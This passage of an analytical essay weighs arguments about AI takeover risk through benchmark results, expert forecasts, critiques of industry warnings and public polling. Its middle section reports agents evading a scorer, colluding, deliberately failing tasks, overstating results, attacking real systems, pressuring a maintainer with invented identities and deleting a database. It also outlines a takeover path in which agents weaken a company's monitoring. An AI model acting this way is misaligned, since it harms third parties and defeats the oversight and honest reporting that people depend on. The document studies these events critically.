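The next day, with colleagues, they examined Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They found that the "single prompt" behind it ran to thousands of lines, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Even so, these careful critics conceded that the experiment was part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

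They disagree with campaigners mainly over what to do. They recommend resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is catastrophic. They write that drastic measures against superintelligence will "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), because the likely harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also doubt that states could enforce limits on AI, because they see no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty depends on advanced chips being such a bottleneck.

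These are sensible tests, and they give different results for different dangers. If a criminal misuses a model, a ban on releasing it restricts a company that committed no crime. But if a company's own agents attack somebody during a test, the company is responsible, and a rule about how it runs such tests is not extraordinary in that sense.

None of these three positions justifies inaction. Newport wants outside intervention because he thinks the companies won't reform themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest heavily in resilience.

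### How quickly the limits are moving

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with something new by putting it into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

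The Remote Labor Index, which is closer to ordinary work, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. The agent still fails on most projects, but it is hard to call a system narrow when it can do two-fifths of such a varied set.

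AI has also solved problems that had defeated human experts. In September, as Axios reported, an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October. The models cannot have copied these proofs, because nobody had found them before. But mathematics suits present training methods unusually well, because a computer can check whether a proof is right. An agent trying to win a struggle with a government would get no such feedback.

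The third premise depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios, and in September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". But coming up with research ideas is different from writing code for them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

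Reliability has also lagged. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of them correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question, the average fell to 86 percent. Failures of visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, which supports LeCun's complaint about what models learn from text.

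The second premise is out of date about breadth and autonomy but still largely right about reliability. The third premise is much harder to defend than it was a year ago. A critic can fairly say that models have not yet shown they can replace the best AI researchers. But a critic who says they won't be able to soon would have to explain why this ability will improve so much more slowly than the others.

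### Two incidents in July 2026

The best evidence about autonomy and unwanted goals comes from the attack on Hugging Face rather than from benchmarks. Early accounts described a few OpenAI models stealing the answers to a hacking test. In late August, OpenAI published its findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on part of the incident.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but more than 1,200 found a way to communicate, and more than 700 took part in the attack (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*). Most of them could already work out the answers by cheating and were looking for ways to keep the automatic scoring system from detecting it. Some agents accepted failure on their own tasks so that the group could learn more about how the scoring worked.

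The attack did not raise the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scoring system did not make the check they were trying to defeat. The agents also got in each other's way, and OpenAI concluded that they were "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". But they rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

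The other incident occurred when the British government's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute knows of no harm, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

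At first nobody could tell whether the model had treated the target as real or as part of an exercise. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the model attacked no less often. When asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so it could state what people want and still act against it. The institute published these results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

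Anthropic had already disclosed three other cases, in which Claude models entered real computer systems because of a mistake in an outside company's test environment (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Raghavan and Schneier's *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a company's database and all its backups during routine work. We can't calculate a failure rate from such lists because nobody has counted the tasks agents completed without trouble.

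Together, the incidents show that AI agents can leave their assigned task without being told to, pursue an unwanted aim for days, cooperate on it and get through real defences.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about takeover. In both cases the developers or testers had asked for hacking and had switched off some safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* noted that, at the time of its first report, the institute saw no clear sign that the same behaviour would occur outside tests. None of the agents kept what they had gained once people acted against them, and there is no evidence that they sought power beyond what seemed useful for the test.

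People who agree on these facts interpret them differently. Marcus, interviewed for PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, said the systems were clearly getting stronger and blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic containment and monitoring. Newport called the experiments reckless and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". But Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, found the incident far more severe than she had expected. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

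Nobody can measure that distance, so the percentage is best read as an expression of alarm. Her reasoning is more useful. She sees a jump in the agents' cooperation, deception and ambition over what researchers had seen before, and fears what another jump of that size would bring. Agents might set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and weaken the company's monitoring, until they controlled how it built its next systems. Governments that relied on those systems would then be exposed. She expects frontier agents to be capable of the first stage, the hidden operation, within about six months, by the end of February 2027. The later stages depend on people handing over more and more work without noticing a problem.

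The carelessness that Newport and Marcus describe does not make Cotra's fear unreasonable. A competent company could have prevented this attack with better isolation and closer monitoring, but the July incidents do not show whether the same measures would work against agents that were better at hiding.

### Whether it is safe to wait

Even if no present system could take over, whether people can wait depends on how long safeguards take to build, how much warning there will be, and whether there will be later chances to step in.

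Russell imagines that astronomers find a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody knows how long it would take. In a 2023 essay for Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use asteroids to argue the opposite. They argue that humanity spends relatively little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing. The two examples are compatible, since Russell assumes that astronomers have already found an asteroid on course to hit, while the essay considers the risk when they have not. But even an improbable impact justifies paying for telescopes. The equivalent for AI would be independent testing and incident reporting, which cost little compared with a halt.

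Expert forecasts suggest that there may be decades left. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting events) when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The institute published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

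These dates are a serious challenge to anyone who is confident of superintelligence within a few years. But about half of the experts gave a date earlier than the median, and they answered before the July incidents and the autumn's results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3. A system could also become dangerous before it reaches the milestone, for example if it were superb at hacking but still mediocre at accounting.

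Some safeguards take decades too. Kapoor and Narayanan cite nuclear non-proliferation as an example of how costly and slow international control can be. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, twenty-five years after the first atomic bombs. An AI treaty that took as long, starting now, would come into force in 2051, a year after the median expert's date. A company, by contrast, can cut its test agents off from the internet in days. Waiting for better evidence therefore makes more sense for quick measures than for slow ones, even on the experts' long timelines. The lack of better evidence is also a stronger argument against halting development today than against preparing the means to slow it.

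Some people expect plenty of warning before an AI takeover. Asked about AI and extinction in 2016, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it.) But in July 2026 OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face, Kahn reports. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face overcame the attack partly because many of the agents stopped running. METR and Redwood could not determine why, but thought OpenAI had probably ended the agents' tests without realising what the agents were doing.

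Later warnings may be harder to interpret. The investigators already needed AI models to get through the agents' messages, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, found the models' analysis often wrong or overconfident. Cotra points out that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not human investigators, and doubts there will be another warning this clear before it is too late. In the institute's October tests, newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell whether they had become safer or only better at recognising tests.

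Richards and colleagues make the best case that people will have later chances to intervene. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would have reason to preserve humanity. It could do without people only if machines ran everything from mining to chip-making, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. People could stop at each large step toward such an economy.

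AI's dependence on people's work is a strong argument against sudden extinction but a much weaker one against takeover. Rulers have long depended on farmers without letting them rule, and an AI could likewise depend on people's work without needing their consent. Axios reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI has described agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. A data centre owner who rented machines to such an agent would be keeping it running, perhaps without knowing that the customer was an AI.

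Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate the checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it. They think the later ones are nearly worthless, because a superintelligence could acquire resources by persuasion or hacking and would prepare for any attempt to shut it down. That follows almost by definition if the system is good enough at everything, but it is little reason to expect the same of weaker systems. OpenAI did shut down its agents in July, and both it and Anthropic then paused some of their training.

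Checkpoints are therefore most useful before superintelligence, but Swoboda and colleagues find two difficulties with them. People must recognise that a system is becoming dangerous, although new abilities often surprise even its developers, and they must then agree to stop. No laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023, when much less money was at stake. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one", which assumes that people will recognise such a computer and that nobody will build it anyway.

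Richards and colleagues' checkpoints are also mostly physical, such as automated mines, automated factories and weapons under AI control. The route that worries Cotra begins inside an AI company's own computers and would not reach any of these checkpoints until late. Richards and colleagues remark that "data centers do not build themselves", so people can always decide not to expand them. That is true, but companies are now building data centres as fast as they can, and nobody has specified what an AI would have to do for them to stop.

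## The objections that the warnings are self-serving, distracting or have been wrong before

In mid-September 2026, days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Vice President Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them. He compared their request to "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

Vance was questioning the companies' motives, not making a claim about what AI can do. Other critics think the warnings draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Others point out that people have given similar warnings before and nothing happened. Any of these complaints could be justified even if the danger were real.

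### Who gains from the warnings

The argument from self-interest has four steps:

1. AI companies gain when people think their products are immensely powerful, and when regulation burdens their rivals.
2. Warnings of AI takeover help them with both.
3. So the companies give the warnings for gain and not because they believe them.
4. So everyone else can disregard the warnings.

The first step of the objection is right, since AI companies can benefit from dramatic claims about their technology. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that a company building "humanity's last invention" can avoid ordinary questions about when it will make a profit, and that its leaders can present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality*, the linguist Emily Bender says that when companies say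 "AI", they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, says that the industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. He complains that journalists hardly asked where Jacob Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. This complaint is fair, since training language models doesn't make someone an expert on how governments or armies would respond to a takeover. Companies may have exploited the story, but it is older than the industry. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and O'Sullivan goes back to John von Neumann and I. J. Good, who had no AI products to sell.

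The other possible gain is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules or regulators that serve its interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Rules can damage start-ups. A $10 million safety audit would take 0.1 percent of a year's revenue from a company with $10 billion, but half of it from a start-up with $20 million.

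Amodei rejected Sacks's charge, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). One way to test the charge is to see whom a proposed rule would burden. California's frontier AI law of September 2025, which Anthropic had supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares almost every start-up. A licence that every developer had to obtain would fit the charge much better.

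People can also worry about regulatory capture and still want regulation, as long as AI companies don't write the rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump "a fool" for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The second step is less certain than it looks. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the dangers of their products. AI is somewhat different, because saying that a product could overpower humanity also implies that it is powerful. But investors do not seem to have welcomed the September calls. The American Bazaar, Sunil's outlet, reported that AI shares fell after the chief executives united behind a slowdown.

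Some critics reject the third step themselves. In an interview on the *All-In Podcast*, Vance said that everyone he knew described Amodei as earnest, and added, "It's not about regulatory capture; he genuinely cares about this" (quoted at length in Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026). Ball thinks the technology companies have promoted their myth so successfully that they now seem to believe it. Self-interest could still influence sincere beliefs, since people find it easy to believe what flatters or enriches them. That is a good reason to look for evidence from people who do not share the companies' interests.

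### Whether people who believed it would stop

In the same interview, Vance told the companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." If it was too late for that, he said, they should build defences. He complained that Anthropic had brought a hacking tool into the world with its newest models while other companies, desperate to protect themselves, could not get the defensive tools they needed.

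Sacks took a similar position, telling the companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability, rather than government approval, to keep them careful. He also said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

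This is reasonable moral advice, because a company doesn't need a new law to be careful. Liability is a weaker answer to a catastrophe, since a company can't pay out more than it owns. But many people also treat the companies' behaviour as evidence about the danger. They reason that anyone who believed their work might kill everyone would stop, so the companies, which have not stopped, must not believe it.

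A company leader can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still keep building it, if they think stopping alone would not make the world safer. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if the company continues, and 12 percent if it stops and a more careless rival takes the lead. This reasoning is suspiciously convenient for someone who profits from continuing, but it is not contradictory. People also do things they believe are dangerous, such as smoking, for less respectable reasons.

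So a company's decision to continue is only weak evidence that its leaders don't believe the warnings, and better evidence that they will not restrain themselves. O'Sullivan recalls that in November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave en masse, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity". That goes too far, since the dispute was about Altman's honesty rather than a dangerous model, and the employees may have had many reasons for their loyalty. But the board could not enforce its decision against the wishes of the staff and the main investor, which is a problem for Vance's advice that companies should "look inward" instead of asking for regulation.

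Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Coxon gave up his career in AI. Anyone who treats staying in the field as evidence that a researcher doesn't believe the warnings should count these departures as evidence of belief. Ball finds it odd that the resignation of a "junior researcher" drew so much attention. That may be odd, but Coxon's rank has little to do with his sincerity.

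### Warnings from outside the companies

Many people who warn about AI have no AI company to promote. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, philanthropists, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside the heads of AI companies.

However, these people can have their own interests. O'Sullivan describes how donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, put large sums into AI safety research. He argues that the money influenced what researchers studied and whom governments listened to. Authors sell books, and campaign groups need donations. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. On the other side, Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he said AI's current problems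 deserved our full attention.

If we ignored everyone with a stake in the debate, we would have hardly anyone left to listen to. Motives matter most when we can't check a claim. If a company would warn of takeover whether or not the danger was real, its warning isn't evidence either way, and neither is a warning based entirely on films.

Motives matter much less when outsiders can check a claim, as METR and Redwood did for part of the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Security Institute, which does not sell AI models, saw similar behaviour in its own tests.

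### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, sees the talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that such talk takes the focus away from "things that are really important right now". As examples of such things, O'Sullivan cites algorithms that time the movements of Amazon warehouse workers, moderators who suffer trauma from the material they screen, and police who use facial recognition to identify protesters.

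Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Talk of extinction takes up public and political attention.
2. Attention is limited, so present harms get less of it.
3. Present harms deserve that attention more, because they are real and extinction is speculative.
4. So people should talk much less about extinction.

The third premise depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance were 10 percent, nobody would call the warnings a distraction. Mitchell thinks the chance is far lower because she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. People who accept the orthogonality thesis think it could, so calling the warnings a distraction can't settle their disagreement.

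In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* replies with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. This is why people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. The principle doesn't establish how likely an AI catastrophe is, but it does mean that calling the danger speculative isn't enough to dismiss it.

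The second premise is partly a psychological claim that researchers can test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

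Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential threats differed from those of the control group. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running many tests.

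| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

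The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. The only sign that they distracted people is the 0.42-point fall in May, which just missed significance after the correction. The larger June experiment did not repeat it, and its figures are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. In June, people in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, and more capable of causing it.

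Hoes and Gilardi do not seem to have been hoping for a result that would support people who fear a takeover. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes, in a somewhat annoyed tone, that Hoes announced the result on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom".

However, survey participants can rate both dangers highly without choosing between them, while parliaments and foundations have to divide limited time and money between issues such as superintelligence and facial recognition. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, therefore say that the experiments leave open whether such stories affect agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, not after following the news for years.

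The evidence on whether the warnings distract governments from current harms is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that they do. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan accepts that the order mentions civil rights and labour, but says it kept its most forceful obligations for companies training very large models. He adds that Britain built a taskforce around extreme risks, while the protection of workers from algorithmic management still depends on inadequate older laws.

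Both accounts of the order are accurate, but neither shows what governments would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. They might have regulated warehouse software or ignored AI altogether. Bareis and colleagues also argue that speculation about existential risk hinders the regulation of present harms, and they want attention to shift to how people and institutions use AI now. To show that this trade-off exists, researchers would have to track budgets and legislative time and see whether one subject gets less when the other gets more.

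The two agendas sometimes conflict. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased or toxic material from training data, which could reduce present harms but might do nothing to prevent extinction. Other measures serve both agendas, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents and let outsiders inspect their models. Inspectors can look for discrimination as well as for attempts to escape control.

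### Earlier warnings that came to nothing

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists the ways technology was predicted to destroy civilisation: nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. Civilisation is still here, and Palladium concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

The objection that earlier warnings were wrong groups predictions of certain catastrophe with warnings of possible catastrophe. If the catastrophe does not happen, that refutes a prediction that it was certain, but is much weaker evidence against a warning that it was possible. In 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most. Nobody used one in war or terrorism in that time, so his forecast failed. Someone who had said only that there was a serious risk of nuclear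 war would not have been wrong, and in October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to one.

Some dangers also shrink because people heed the warnings, as when governments passed laws against pollution. The record of extinction warnings is bound to look bad, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. The record of warnings about smaller disasters is more informative, and it includes a few about AI that we can check.

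The clearest failed warning is Elon Musk's. In November 2014 he posted a comment on the website Edge, later deleted, that put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most", and said he was not crying wolf. Ten years passed without anything that most people would describe in those words. Optimists have made the same kind of mistake. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years, and O'Sullivan observes that such forecasts have been slipping ever since. These errors are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they do not show that the predicted event will never happen.

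Critics often mention GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam and abuse. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic and wrote the post that provoked Sacks, was OpenAI's policy director at the time. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

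OpenAI's caution probably doesn't explain why so little happened, since two recent graduates of Brown University had built and published their own copy of the model by August. GPT-2 was not good enough to do much damage. But OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment and named some possible kinds of misuse, without predicting a catastrophe, and these kinds of misuse did appear once models improved. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert propaganda campaigns linked to Russia, China and Iran had used its models but gained little real audience. OpenAI had been right about the kind of harm, but several years early.

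The pause letter of March 2023 is harder to judge because its best-known passages are questions, such as whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and a question can't be false. But the signatories also asked laboratories to stop immediately, which implies urgency. Developers went on to train much stronger models, and nobody has identified a disaster in the following six months that a pause would have prevented. In that respect the letter looks premature. Its description of a race to build systems that even their creators can't reliably control has held up better, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

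How reassuring nearly four years without a catastrophe should be depends on what people were claiming. Suppose you think it equally likely that AI poses no risk of catastrophe and that it poses a risk of 1 percent a year. Four years without a catastrophe are certain if there is no risk, and have a probability of 0.99⁴, or about 96 percent, if the risk is 1 percent a year. Your belief that the risk exists should therefore fall only from 50 percent to 0.96 / (1 + 0.96), or about 49 percent.

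| Claimed risk per year | Chance of four quiet years if the claim is true | Belief in the claim afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 49% |
| 20% | 41% | 29% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% |

It would take 69 years without a catastrophe to halve the odds of the claim that the risk is 1 percent a year. Yet that risk adds up to about a 40 percent chance of catastrophe over 50 years. Four years without a catastrophe do count heavily against anyone who claimed in 2022 that the risk was already 50 percent a year.

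These calculations assume that the risk stays the same from year to year, while most people who fear a takeover say that it grows as AI improves. If so, we can learn even less about stronger models from quiet years with weaker ones. That view is sensible, but it also lets someone keep warning forever without being proved wrong, so critics can fairly ask for forecasts with dates. Some now exist. Ajeya Cotra's forecast about hidden operations falls due at the end of February 2027, and Amodei's about a botnet falls due between March and September. Both concern what agents will be able to do, not what they will do, so checking them will require careful tests.

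## How much concern there is and how much has been done

In the last week of September 2026, about two weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, two organisations polled Americans about AI. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". But most Americans who voted in the midterm elections five weeks later were thinking about other issues.

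These answers are consistent if we separate four things that polls often mix: thinking a danger is possible, worrying about it, supporting a policy against it, and caring enough to let it affect a vote. People can think AI might end humanity without worrying about it, worry about it but oppose a pause, or support a pause but vote on other issues, such as petrol prices.

### Belief, worry and support for a policy

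In a May 2023 Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults for Reuters, 61 percent agreed that AI could threaten the future of humanity and 22 percent disagreed. Someone who thought the chance was only one in a thousand could also agree, so the poll doesn't measure how likely people thought the threat was.

Worry is harder to track because polls word the question differently. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's figure was 73 percent, but its phrase "could potentially threaten" is much milder than "cause the end", and more people will say they are concerned about it. The 27-point difference is therefore not a reliable measure of any change in worry.

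Questions that pollsters repeat in the same words are a better guide. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that about half said they were this summer, and TechSpot's *Pew survey* puts the figure at 52 percent. Pew also found 52 percent in August 2023. Concern is rising among young adults, and Park's title links it to jobs. In September, 53 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had changed little since March, despite the attack on Hugging Face and the chief executives' warnings in between.

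The public has not become much gloomier about AI in general, but worry about its dangers may still have grown, because someone can expect a useful assistant and still fear what a later system might do. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

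The parties are closer on policy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. Only about half gave the same priority to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That figure is more informative than most because the question included a trade-off.

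Support for a halt is much lower. When Quinnipiac offered four views about what American AI companies should do, 30 percent of respondents said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said they should slow down. The first option is roughly a conditional pause, and the second is closer to Amodei's position. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published a week earlier, likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, although most worried that models would act on their own to harm people.

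A prohibition on superintelligence gets more support than a halt when people consider the prohibition by itself. In 2023, the non-profit Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey found that 63 percent of American adults supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, and about seven in ten supported government regulation that slows AI development. In a poll of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time, which would be a reason to doubt its figure, but the AIMS survey had already found nearly the same level of support.

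Both results are consistent with Quinnipiac's 30 percent, because a ban on superintelligence covers less than a halt to "powerful AI systems". AIMS respondents were also asked whether they agreed or disagreed with a ban, and some people agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable. Quinnipiac offered a milder alternative, and most respondents who wanted some restraint chose it.

All these respondents were American, and Americans worry about AI more than people in most other countries do. In a Pew survey of 25 countries published in October 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 34 percent in the median country. Campaigners for a worldwide halt would have to persuade governments whose voters are less worried about AI than Americans are.

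### One poll, two answers

Quinnipiac's 73 percent may not measure how many Americans fear an AI takeover. When Quinnipiac asked the same people which worried them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, 52 percent chose people and 33 percent chose the agents.

People could answer the two questions differently without changing their minds. The first did not specify who would be responsible, so a respondent who imagined a terrorist using a chatbot to design a virus could truthfully express concern about human survival. Respondents could also do so without setting aside another worry, whereas the second question made them rank two dangers, so anyone who feared both had to leave one out.

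So 73 percent is too high an estimate of the share of people who worry about loss of control, and 33 percent is probably too low. A campaigner can accurately quote the first figure and a sceptic the second, both from the same poll. To find the true share, pollsters would have to ask directly whether people worry about being unable to correct or shut down an AI system, without offering human misuse as an alternative answer.

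### Whether AI affects votes

Salience is how much an issue weighs with people against other issues. From 8 to 12 October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives these results:

| Issue | Share who counted it among the most important |
|---|---|
| Economy | 85% |
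| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

Thirty-five percent is a respectable figure for an issue new to elections. But even if all of those people also thought AI was developing too fast, they would be only a little over half of the 64 percent who think so. Some of them must also care about AI for other reasons. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

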